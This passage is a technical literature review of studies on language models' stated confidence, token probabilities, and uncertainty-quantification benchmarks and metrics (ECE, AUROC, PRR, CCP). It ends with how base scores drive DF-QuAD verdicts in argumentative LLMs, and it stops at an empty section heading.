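If a model evaluates its answer, its stated confidence should depend on the same internal information that predicts whether the answer is right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found little sign of this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One linear probe predicted how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that only asked for the answer. A second probe predicted stated confidence, using activations from a prompt that only asked for a rating. Both probes worked on new questions, but the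 cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

A low cosine is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. A removal test is more convincing. After the researchers deleted the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the activations kept 96% to 99% of their power to predict stated confidence. Deleting the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence left 72% to 96% of the power to predict accuracy.

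These models rated their confidence before answering, whereas Gemma rated its confidence in a finished answer. Both studies can therefore be right, since a finished answer may provide information about its accuracy that the question alone does not.

Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". They measured the confidence and accuracy directions differently here, by comparing average activations for high and low values. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together. The effect's name is misleading because the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The result concerns the combined request, so it does not conflict with the finding that reasoning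 before the rating can help.

Finally, they used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. On competition math problems, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence that the confidence direction controls the number the model writes. Anyone who wanted a better confidence score could use the probe's estimate directly, without steering.

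### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers. They tested two models, each with 3 billion parameters, that answered a question and then rated the answer in a second turn. The researchers took wrong answers with high ratings, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the cases where the model's preference for a high rating fell sharply. They then traced which components caused the fall.

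The circuit responsible for the preference for high ratings was small and mostly in the middle and late layers. In each model, cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of that preference. Largely the same components appeared on all three sets of questions.

In one control experiment, the researchers tried four kinds of replacement and measured the average change in the gap between the logits for high and low ratings. In their example, the model had wrongly given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect".

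| Replacement answer | Example | Change in logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered confidence about as much as replacing it with "board game" did. The circuit therefore seems to respond to whether the answer is the one the model chose, and hardly at all to whether it is correct. All four replacements appeared in the model's own turn, so the authorship effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found cannot explain the drop.

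The study selected cases where the correct answer reduced confidence, so it does not show that a correct answer never raises these models' confidence. In other cases the correct answer did raise it, and the top ten components were entirely different.

Changing the circuit also improved calibration. For Llama 3.2 3B on one set of trivia questions, replacing the activations of ten components with averages cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. Milder steering gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The full replacement probably removed some useful information along with the overconfidence.

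### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

The model's activations contain information about accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, so training might bring that information out. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. A linear probe produced the prediction, and its target was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Stated confidence before training correlated with accuracy at 0.04, while the probe's score after training correlated at 0.73 on topics outside the training data.

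The researchers then checked what the trained score followed. Besides accuracy, they measured output consistency, or how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one of the $M$ options:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on a wrong option and 0.01 on each of the other three. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy on the question is 0.01.

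On medical questions, the trained score of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It overestimated accuracy most when the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The reverse was true for arithmetic, where the score's correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

The difference seems to depend on how far the test questions are from the training data. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, while training included harder multiplication and easy addition. The medical test covered separate specialties. When models trained on arithmetic moved to science or medicine, their scores also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the shift towards consistency grew steadily with distance from the training questions.

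Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how well it does on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar topics, it can only judge by how strongly it favors its answer, so it may be unable to distinguish a false answer from a true one that it favors just as strongly.

This is a problem for any plan to train confidence on claims with known answers and then apply it to arguments. If the arguments are very different from the training data, the score may mostly reflect how settled the model's view is. The experiments did not test this prediction, because they used only factual questions without reasoning.

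### Confidence and the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether a model's confidence affects what else it does, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. Kumaran and colleagues first measured confidence without mentioning abstention, then let the model answer "5" to decline a question. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

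Token confidence from the first round predicted these choices far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and each 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for token confidence.

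To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence on 500 questions. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in how the model used confidence to decide whether to abstain.

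The steering result is strong, but the split is less convincing because much of the link between the confidence measure and abstention holds by definition. The measure included the probability of the "5" option, and the model abstained whenever "5" was its most likely reply.

The models could also follow an explicit rule, such as answering only when more than 70% confident, but whether they did depended on the prompt's wording. With the first prompt, Gemma almost never abstained at thresholds below 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of that prompt and used the one that worked best.

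In a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether stated confidence is more closely tied to this decision or to being right. Models answered a question and rated their confidence in the answer, then later decided whether to commit to it or withdraw it. The table gives medians over combinations of four models, all without reasoning, and two datasets.

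| Score | AUROC for commitment minus AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten classes | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | +0.20 |
| Token confidence | +0.018 |

Stated confidence predicted the model's later decision much better than it predicted the truth, while token confidence predicted both about equally well. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

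### Why the two scores differ

When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could explain, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted correctness little better than chance. So the part of Gemma's ratings that token probabilities miss may mostly reflect the model's commitment to its answer. That would explain how stated confidence can contain more information and still rank answers slightly worse. Kumaran's test used multiple-choice questions, where token probabilities work especially well, so it may understate what stated confidence adds elsewhere.

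Stated confidence is also poor partly because it doesn't use all the information about accuracy that the model has computed. In Gemma 3 4B, the small model whose stated confidence was barely above chance, Cacioli found that a linear probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.701 for token probabilities, so token probabilities missed some of this information too.

It is harder to explain why stated confidence sometimes works very well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence in two models on 100 trivia questions, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. The models made only nine and eight errors, so the exact values are uncertain, but a score that tracked only commitment should not do this well unless commitment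 tracked the truth. It may do so more closely in larger or newer models, but outside researchers cannot check this in closed models without access to the activations.

None of these studies looked inside a model while it scored an argument. They mostly used answers of a few words or a single letter, which the model could check against the question. An argument is a paragraph written to support an assigned side, so the model might judge how well it supports that side, whether it is true, or whether it resembles what the model would have written. The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found makes the last possibility a concern for argumentative LLMs, which usually score arguments they have just written.

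## How measurement choices decide which score looks better

Early comparisons of stated confidence with other scores reached conflicting conclusions. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than agreement among ten samples. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that sample agreement was better than stated confidence (*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*). That same year, Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities were better than stated confidence for less common questions (*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*).

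Different models and questions could explain some of the disagreement, but the studies also measured their scores differently. Kim and Kang checked the methods of twelve such comparisons. Tian and colleagues seem to have sampled answers with a prompt that did not mention confidence, while Xiong and colleagues used one that asked for reasoning, an answer and a confidence. Ni and colleagues read token probabilities under a prompt that also told the model to mark its answer as certain or uncertain. Some of the papers did not state which prompt they used when sampling answers or reading token probabilities.

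### The same answers in three contexts

Kim and Kang tested how much such choices matter, using five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, or settings, had 734 to 1,155 questions. With the one-turn prompt of Tian and colleagues, they asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, which was its stated confidence. They then labeled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answers.

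The researchers kept all three fixed and recomputed only the token confidence, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They did this in three scoring contexts, meaning three different texts placed before the same answer:

- In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the answer.
- In the answer slot, the user's message is the question alone, and the reply starts with "Answer:".
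- In the guess slot, the user's message is the full prompt requesting a guess and a probability, and the reply starts with "Guess:". This is where the model originally wrote the answer.

They then compared the two scores using the gap between them on a metric $M$:

$$g=M(\text{stated confidence})-M(\text{token confidence})$$

Moving from the bare context to the guess slot changed the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, compared with an initial average size of 0.304. The AUROC gap changed by 0.189, compared with an initial average size of 0.145. The text before the answer therefore mattered about as much as the choice between the two scores.

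| Score, averaged over 20 settings | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence, answer slot | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token confidence, guess slot | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE of token confidence hides the effect. It is about 0.31 in both the bare context and the guess slot, because increases in some settings cancelled out decreases in others. Average token confidence was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the guess slot, and accuracy was usually in between. The guess slot therefore makes calibration look better for a model that is right 70% of the time, but worse for one that is right 30% of the time. Consistent with this, the guess slot gave better calibration in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the settings below 50%.

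The better score changed in 8 of the 20 settings under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only settings where the 95% intervals showed a clear winner in both contexts. The AUROC winner changed in five more settings, but the difference could have been noise.

The change in AUROC is more important. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a rescaling that keeps this order cannot explain the change. Suppose a correct answer has a token confidence of 0.10 in the bare context and a wrong answer has 0.15. If they score 0.90 and 0.65 in the guess slot, both scores have risen, and the correct answer now ranks higher. Token AUROC rose in all 20 settings, so token confidence in the guess slot contains information about correctness that is missing from the bare context.

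### Which part of the prompt matters

Chat models often answer a question in a full sentence, so if the prompt contains only the question, the probability of a short answer may mostly reflect how the model words its replies. Telling the model to reply with only a short guess would remove much of this irrelevant variation.

The prompt ablation is consistent with this explanation. Kim and Kang started from the answer slot and changed one part of the text at a time:

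| Text before the answer | Token AUROC | Average token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, then "Answer:" | 0.549 | 0.185 |
| Question alone, then "Guess:" | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess added | 0.719 | 0.582 |
| Rest of the output format added | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| Request for a probability added | 0.757 | 0.732 |

The short-guess instruction made the largest difference. Asking for a probability raised the scores but had almost no effect on the ranking. The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes were made, so the table does not show how much each would contribute by itself.

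A prompt that doesn't ask for confidence is not necessarily a neutral baseline. Neither the plain question nor the short-guess instruction asks for it, but they produced different winners in four settings under ECE and three under AUROC. With the short-guess instruction as the baseline, moving to the guess slot changed the gap by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and no winner clearly changed.

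Answers also score higher in the context that produced them. On questions where the confidence prompt and the short-guess instruction led a model to different answers, the confidence prompt's answer scored 0.318 higher than the other answer in the guess slot and 0.121 lower under the short-guess instruction. A system that takes text from one prompt or model and measures its token confidence in another will therefore tend to give that text a lower score, even if it is equally good. A threshold that works for the model's own answers would then reject too many of the others.

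The shift was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, where the guess slot improved token AUROC in only 9 of 20 settings. But many of the base models' replies didn't follow the requested format and were left out. All the answers were short, and the models did not reason before giving them.

### How labels and answer format change the result

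The rule for grading answers can also change which score looks better. By default, Kim and Kang counted an answer as correct if it matched an accepted answer or if either text contained the other. Requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7% in the 15 settings without TruthfulQA. It also moved the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context, always in favor of token confidence, but by only 0.005 in the guess slot.

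Suppose, for example, that stated confidence is always 0.80 and accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.40 under the stricter rule. The error in stated confidence rises from 0.30 to 0.40. If token confidence is always 0.15, its error falls from 0.35 to 0.25, and it becomes the better score. But if token confidence is always 0.75, both scores are above accuracy, so both errors grow by 0.10 and the gap between them stays the same.

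The context mattered much less when the models saw four options and replied with a letter. It then moved the AUROC gap by 0.043 on average and never changed which score ranked better. The ECE gap moved by at most 0.057 for four of the models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. The effect was probably smaller because the bare multiple-choice prompt already asks for a single letter, which leaves less room for different wordings. P(True) also uses a fixed set of short replies, so it may be fairly stable too, but the Qwen3.5-9B results are a reason to check each model.

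### What stated confidence responds to

In a separate experiment, Kim and Kang placed an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. The model gave the reference answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had produced for the same question. The wrong answer scored higher in 22% of pairs, and the two tied in 46%. If a tie counts as half a win, the reference answer won 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

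This is much worse than the AUROC of 0.702 for stated confidence in the main experiment. The two results are not directly comparable, because a plausible wrong answer was available only for questions that another model had got wrong, and those tend to be harder. But AUROC also compares answers to different questions, so a model can do fairly well just by giving higher confidence on easy ones. This helps little in an argumentative LLM, where the arguments for and against a claim are about the same subject.

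Wording also affected stated confidence. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the main form got 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, although both were correct. When the alternative served as the correct answer, the plausible wrong answer scored 0.019 higher than it did. But answers that were obviously wrong, such as the answer to an unrelated question, got an average confidence of only 0.183.

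On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the reference answer. The prompt did not include who wrote each answer. The model may have rated its own answer highly because it still believed it, in which case hiding the author would do little to help.

### Hard questions make stated confidence look worse

Two other studies from 2026 found that stated confidence was worse calibrated than token confidence, but both results depended on the test. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audited small open models on five benchmarks with five versions of each prompt. The table shows the results for MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question.

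| Model | Accuracy | Token ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was worse for every model on this benchmark, even when the prompt asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On the four easier benchmarks, the difference was usually small or favored stated confidence. A model that always states 90% has an ECE of 0.10 on an easy benchmark where it is right 80% of the time, but 0.70 on a hard one where it is right 20% of the time.

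The audit also found large effects from details that papers often omit. One such detail is whether token confidence is the raw probability of the chosen letter or its share of the total probability for all valid letters. Switching between them changed ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral's ECE on a sentiment test was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with shares. Part of that average change came from a mismatch in the audit's own code, which used one rule to find the model's chosen letter and another to grade the answer. With a single rule, the average change was still 0.114.

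Another problem appeared when the prompt told models to reason before answering science questions. The original grading code looked for the correct letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line, and average accuracy came out at 14%. When the same replies were searched with a better method, it was 76%. Under the original grading, even a well-calibrated model would have looked very overconfident.

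Some replies contained no confidence score that the software could read. As a result, with one version of the prompt, Mistral had usable scores for fewer than 5% of questions on three of the five benchmarks. Leaving out such replies can bias a comparison, because the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set.

### Comparing languages with different accuracy

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared models' confidence in English and 16 African languages, using multiple-choice questions professionally translated from English. For seven models, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 in the African languages, against 0.429 for token confidence. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated.

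The two scores came from separate prompts, and the answers matched on only 73% of the African-language questions. Different answers could therefore explain some of the gap between the scores, although stated confidence was also worse on questions where the answers matched. Stated confidence had only slightly more error on a second task, which tested whether one sentence followed from another, so the result may not apply to other kinds of question.

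Token confidence also ranked answers much better in English, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.60 in the African languages. It is hard to tell whether the confidence scores are weaker in those languages or the models find the translated questions harder. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English was as low as in the African languages, the AUROC gap nearly disappeared. When he instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on how he measured and weighted difficulty. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages on the matched questions, so this comparison does not separate the two explanations either.

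The same problem affects comparisons between topics. If a UQ method has a lower AUROC on political claims than on scientific ones, the political claims may just be harder for the model.

Recalibrating the scores separately for each model and language cut expected calibration error (ECE) in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it did not fix how the scores ranked the answers. If a model answered only the questions it was most confident about and kept its error rate as low as in English, it could still answer only about 7.5% of the questions. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could have answered about 51%.

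### How general benchmarks rank UQ methods

Benchmarks for uncertainty quantification (UQ) compare many ways of scoring the same kind of output. The LM-Polygraph benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues covers nearly thirty methods and eleven tasks. Four tasks are question answering (ranging from questions about a passage to grade-school math), two are translation and one is summarisation. The other four involve checking individual claims in biographies that models wrote in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

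Translations and summaries are rarely just right or wrong, so AUROC needs an arbitrary cut-off for what counts as good. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) avoids this by using a quality score for each output. It starts with all the outputs, rejects them one at a time from least to most confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. A good score makes this average rise quickly. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve, then

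$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

The oracle rejects the worst outputs first. A score that does worse than random rejection has a negative PRR.

Suppose a model gives four answers, two right and two wrong. The area is approximately the average of the accuracies after rejecting zero, one, two and three answers. The oracle's accuracies are 0.50, 0.67, 1 and 1, which give an area of 0.79. Random rejection gives an area of 0.50.

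| Answers from least to most confident | Area | PRR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, wrong, right, right | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong, right, wrong, right | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| wrong, right, right, wrong | 0.42 | −0.29 | 0.50 |

The last two rows have the same AUROC, but PRR is much worse when the most confident answer is wrong, because that answer stays in the set longest. PRR is therefore a good choice when confident errors are especially harmful. Like AUROC, it doesn't measure calibration. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced the software, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) both use PRR.

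Sequence likelihood, despite its simplicity, was among the best methods for question answering with two base models. Its average PRR was 0.43 for Stable LM 2 12B and 0.48 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.35 and 0.43 for semantic entropy. P(True) scored 0.03 and −0.03, no better than random. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that these models were too small to judge their own answers. Sampling-based methods did better on translation and summarisation, which fits their advantage on longer outputs.

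The ranking also changed with the type of question. This table gives GPT-4o mini's PRR under several methods that need only the text of its replies.

| Method | Questions about a passage | Trivia | Multiple choice (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity, entailment | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Semantic entropy (counts) | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Stated confidence, one turn | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Stated confidence, second turn | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
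| Stated confidence, several guesses, second turn | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Sampled scores do better than stated confidence when the model answers in its own words, but worse on multiple choice. Averaging over the three tasks would put eccentricity first and hide this reversal. The comparison is also less controlled than Kim and Kang's, because each version of stated confidence used its own prompt. Different prompts could lead to different answers, so the methods were not always scoring the same answers.

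The claim checks are closer to what an argumentative LLM needs, since each score applies to a single statement within a longer text. Here the best method was usually claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which tries to ignore uncertainty about wording. For each token in a claim, it considers the other tokens the model might have written and uses an NLI model to see how each would change the meaning. CCP is the probability of the options that keep the meaning, divided by the total for options that either keep or contradict it:

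$$\mathrm{CCP}=\frac{p(\text{same meaning})}{p(\text{same meaning})+p(\text{contradiction})}$$

For instance, a model writing that someone was born in 1879 might assign probabilities of 0.5 to "1879", 0.3 to "1880" and 0.2 to "March". If the NLI model classifies "March" as neither keeping nor contradicting the meaning, "March" is left out and the score for "1879" is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The claim's confidence is the product of its tokens' scores.

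CCP detected unsupported claims in Mistral 7B's English biographies with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for sequence likelihood and 0.62 for P(True). It tied with P(True) on Chinese biographies and beat it on the rest. CCP requires token probabilities. It measures doubt about whether the facts in an argument are true, not whether they are relevant.

### Long answers that end in a checkable result

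Most uncertainty quantification (UQ) benchmarks use short answers. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long answers to science and math questions from up to 20 open models. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest dataset to 2,403 on the hardest. They generated and stored all the answers before applying every method to the same ones, so differences between methods could not come from differences between samples.

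They tested stated confidence, P(True), CCP and answer consistency, which is the share of ten samples that reach the same final answer. Only answer consistency was well calibrated. Stated confidence showed no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models and only a slight one in reasoning models. They considered only methods that directly give a score from 0 to 1, which excluded semantic entropy and eccentricity.

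This result goes further than Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that samples from base models agreed too little after reasoning through math problems. Unlike them, Müller and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned and reasoning models here. Their multiple-choice method was also unusual, because the model judged whether each option was correct in a separate prompt. This is similar to judging a claim as true or false, so answer consistency is a promising way to score claims.

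Answer consistency does not work for arguments because it compares only the final answers. A model told to argue for a claim will reach the same conclusion every time, so all its arguments would get a score of 1, however weak they were.

In a separate test, Müller and colleagues looked at the probabilities models gave to the answer letters on multiple-choice questions. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose reasoning traces discussed several options, left more probability on the other letters. Because scores clustered in a narrow range can still have a low ECE, the researchers also plotted accuracy against confidence.

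### When labels and scores share a bias

Every comparison so far depends on labels for which answers are correct. If the labels contain random errors, every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but no method gains an unfair advantage. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors related to the confidence scores make some methods look better or worse than they are. More data does not fix this.

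Answer length is the clearest example. Sequence likelihood and word-overlap labels both favor short answers, as in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 30 of each are correct. A score based only on length, with short answers ranked higher, has an AUROC of 0.5. If the grading rule wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers, the same score has an AUROC of 0.65, although it still contains no information about correctness.

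Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice when they tested eight uncertainty quantification methods with seven grading rules, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the methods changed with the grading rule. Answer length, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when a language model graded the answers. They suggest that this length bias may explain why sequence likelihood ranked so highly in *LM-Polygraph*.

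Length bias is probably not the whole explanation. Vashurin and colleagues later graded free-text answers with AlignScore, a trained model that compares meanings, and sequence likelihood still did well on short ones. But their summarisation results show that the grading rule can matter a lot. One method they tested compares a summary's probability with and without the source article. For Stable LM, its PRR was 0.61 with word-overlap grades and 0.04 with AlignScore.

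Santilli and colleagues collected four human judgements for each of 450 answers to see which correctness rules to trust. Language-model graders and AlignScore matched the human judgements most closely. Word-overlap rules also depended heavily on the cut-off for a correct answer, and the best cut-off varied between datasets.

A language-model grader can introduce other biases. If the same model grades the answers and states its confidence in them, it may make the same mistakes both times, so its confidence would look better than it is. A confident writing style could also raise both the grade and the stated confidence. This risk is greater for arguments, because graders cannot compare them with a reference answer and may reward persuasive writing.

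Grading instructions can also affect which score looks better. *Why Don't You Know?* tells its grader to mark an answer as incorrect if it offers several candidates, such as "X or Y", even if one of them is right. This rule is reasonable for questions with a single answer, but it counts openly uncertain replies as errors, which could favor methods that detect hedging. The study checked its grader against a person's labels for 150 answers of each question type.

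### What a comparison should report

These findings support several practices for anyone comparing confidence scores:

- Give the full prompt for each score, including the chat template and the point where the answer starts. For token confidence, also explain how the token probabilities become one number and whether they are shares of the total for the valid options.
- Use the same answer for both scores and for the label. When Kim and Kang broke this rule by reading the token probability of the reference answer, token AUROC in the guess slot rose from 0.757 to 0.783, although that score requires knowing the right answer.
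- Publish the grading rule, check it against human labels, and keep the full replies so that others can grade them again.
- Ask for stated confidence in at least two different ways, and report how many replies contained no readable number.
- Report AUROC or another ranking metric beside ECE, with a plot of accuracy against confidence. Name a winner only if the difference is larger than the statistical uncertainty.
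- When comparing languages or topics, report accuracy and adjust for difficulty if possible.

Developers also need to set thresholds and recalibrate scores using the exact prompt their system will use. Kim and Kang tested token confidence in two contexts, the bare context and the guess slot. When they fitted a correction in one context and applied it to the same answers in the other, the average Brier score was about 0.32 in both directions, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. When they fitted and applied the correction in the same context, the score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the guess slot.

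## How base scores decide the verdict in an argumentative LLM

An argumentative LLM uses a formula to compute its verdict from the base scores, so a bad score can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. This differs from a confidence score attached to an answer, which doesn't change the answer. How easily a bad base score changes the verdict depends on the formula and on which score is wrong.

### From a claim to a verdict

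The original system of Freedman and colleagues judges a claim in four steps:

1. A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. At depth 1 it stops there. At depth 2 it also writes an argument for and an argument against each of these two, which makes six arguments in all.
2. The model states its confidence in each argument, and this number becomes the argument's base score. The claim's own base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's stated confidence that the claim is true.
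3. A formula works inwards from the outermost arguments and computes the claim's final strength.
4. The system returns "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise. Freedman and colleagues did not tune this cut-off.

The language model takes part only in the first two steps. The rest is arithmetic, so the same arguments and scores always give the same verdict. The arguments and scores are a faithful explanation of the verdict in the narrow sense that nothing else enters the calculation. An ordinary model's written reasoning has no such guarantee, since the model may have reached its answer another way. But the arithmetic doesn't show why the model gave an argument 0.85 rather than 0.6. Zhou and colleagues later used the same pipeline to compare ways of getting the scores in step 2.

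### The framework and the formula

The scored arguments form a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), which has four parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{A},\ \mathcal{R}^-,\ \mathcal{R}^+,\ \tau \rangle$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of arguments, including the claim. $\mathcal{R}^-$ lists which arguments attack which, and $\mathcal{R}^+$ lists which support which. The function $\tau$ gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1. In an argumentative LLM, the framework is a tree with the claim at its root, so each argument has exactly one path to the claim.

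A gradual semantics is a rule that turns base scores into final strengths. Most argumentative LLMs use DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced it in 2016, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, to help people make decisions from debates laid out as graphs.

DF-QuAD first combines the strengths $v_1,\dots,v_n$ of an argument's attackers into one number:

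$$\mathcal{F}(v_1,\dots,v_n)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-v_i)$$

It does the same for the supporters. A single attacker keeps its own strength, two attackers at 0.6 combine to 0.84, and a side with no arguments gets 0. If $v_a$ is the result for the attackers, $v_s$ the result for the supporters and $v_0$ the argument's base score, the final strength is

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}v_0-v_0\,(v_a-v_s) & \text{if } v_a\ge v_s\\[2pt] v_0+(1-v_0)\,(v_s-v_a) & \text{if } v_s>v_a\end{cases}$$

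The score moves towards 0 if the attackers are stronger and towards 1 if the supporters are stronger. The stronger side's lead determines how far it moves, so a lead of 0.2 moves the score 20% of the way to that end of the scale.

### The same claim at two depths

The Kepler example had a supporting argument at 0.85 and an attacking argument at 0.70. With a neutral claim score, the supporter leads by 0.15, so the claim's strength is

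$$0.5+0.5\times0.15=0.575$$

and the verdict is "true".

Now suppose the model also writes arguments about these two arguments. The supporter gets its own supporter at 0.6 and its own attacker at 0.8. The attacker gets a supporter at 0.7 and an attacker at 0.5. The formula updates both arguments before it reaches the claim:

| Being updated | Base score | Supporter's strength | Attacker's strength | Final strength |
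|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting argument | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| Attacking argument | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.76 |
| Claim | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46 |

The attacking argument is now the stronger one, and the verdict changes to "false", although the first three base scores have not changed. Both results are close to 0.5, so a fairly small error in one score could reverse either one.

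### With a neutral claim score, the order decides

When $v_0$ is 0.5, both lines of the formula reduce to

$$\sigma=0.5+0.5\,(v_s-v_a)$$

At depth 1, with one argument on each side, the claim's strength is above 0.5 exactly when the supporter scores higher than the attacker. Scores of 0.85 and 0.70 give the same verdict as scores of 0.31 and 0.30. Calibrating the scores therefore doesn't change the verdict, as long as their order stays the same. It does change the claim's strength, which matters if someone reads that number as a probability.

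A tie between two scores leaves the claim at exactly 0.5, which is not above the cut-off, so the system returns "false". A model that uses only a few round numbers will often produce ties, and each tie on a true claim is an error. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pools arguments from several models and has a separate model score them. It accepts a claim at 0.5 or above, so the same tie would return "true".

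At depth 2, the order of the scores alone no longer determines the verdict. In the example above, raising the supporting argument's base score from 0.85 to 0.99 leaves all six argument scores in the same order. But the supporting argument's final strength rises from 0.68 to 0.79, which raises the claim's strength to 0.516 and changes the verdict back to "true".

### An estimated claim score mutes the arguments

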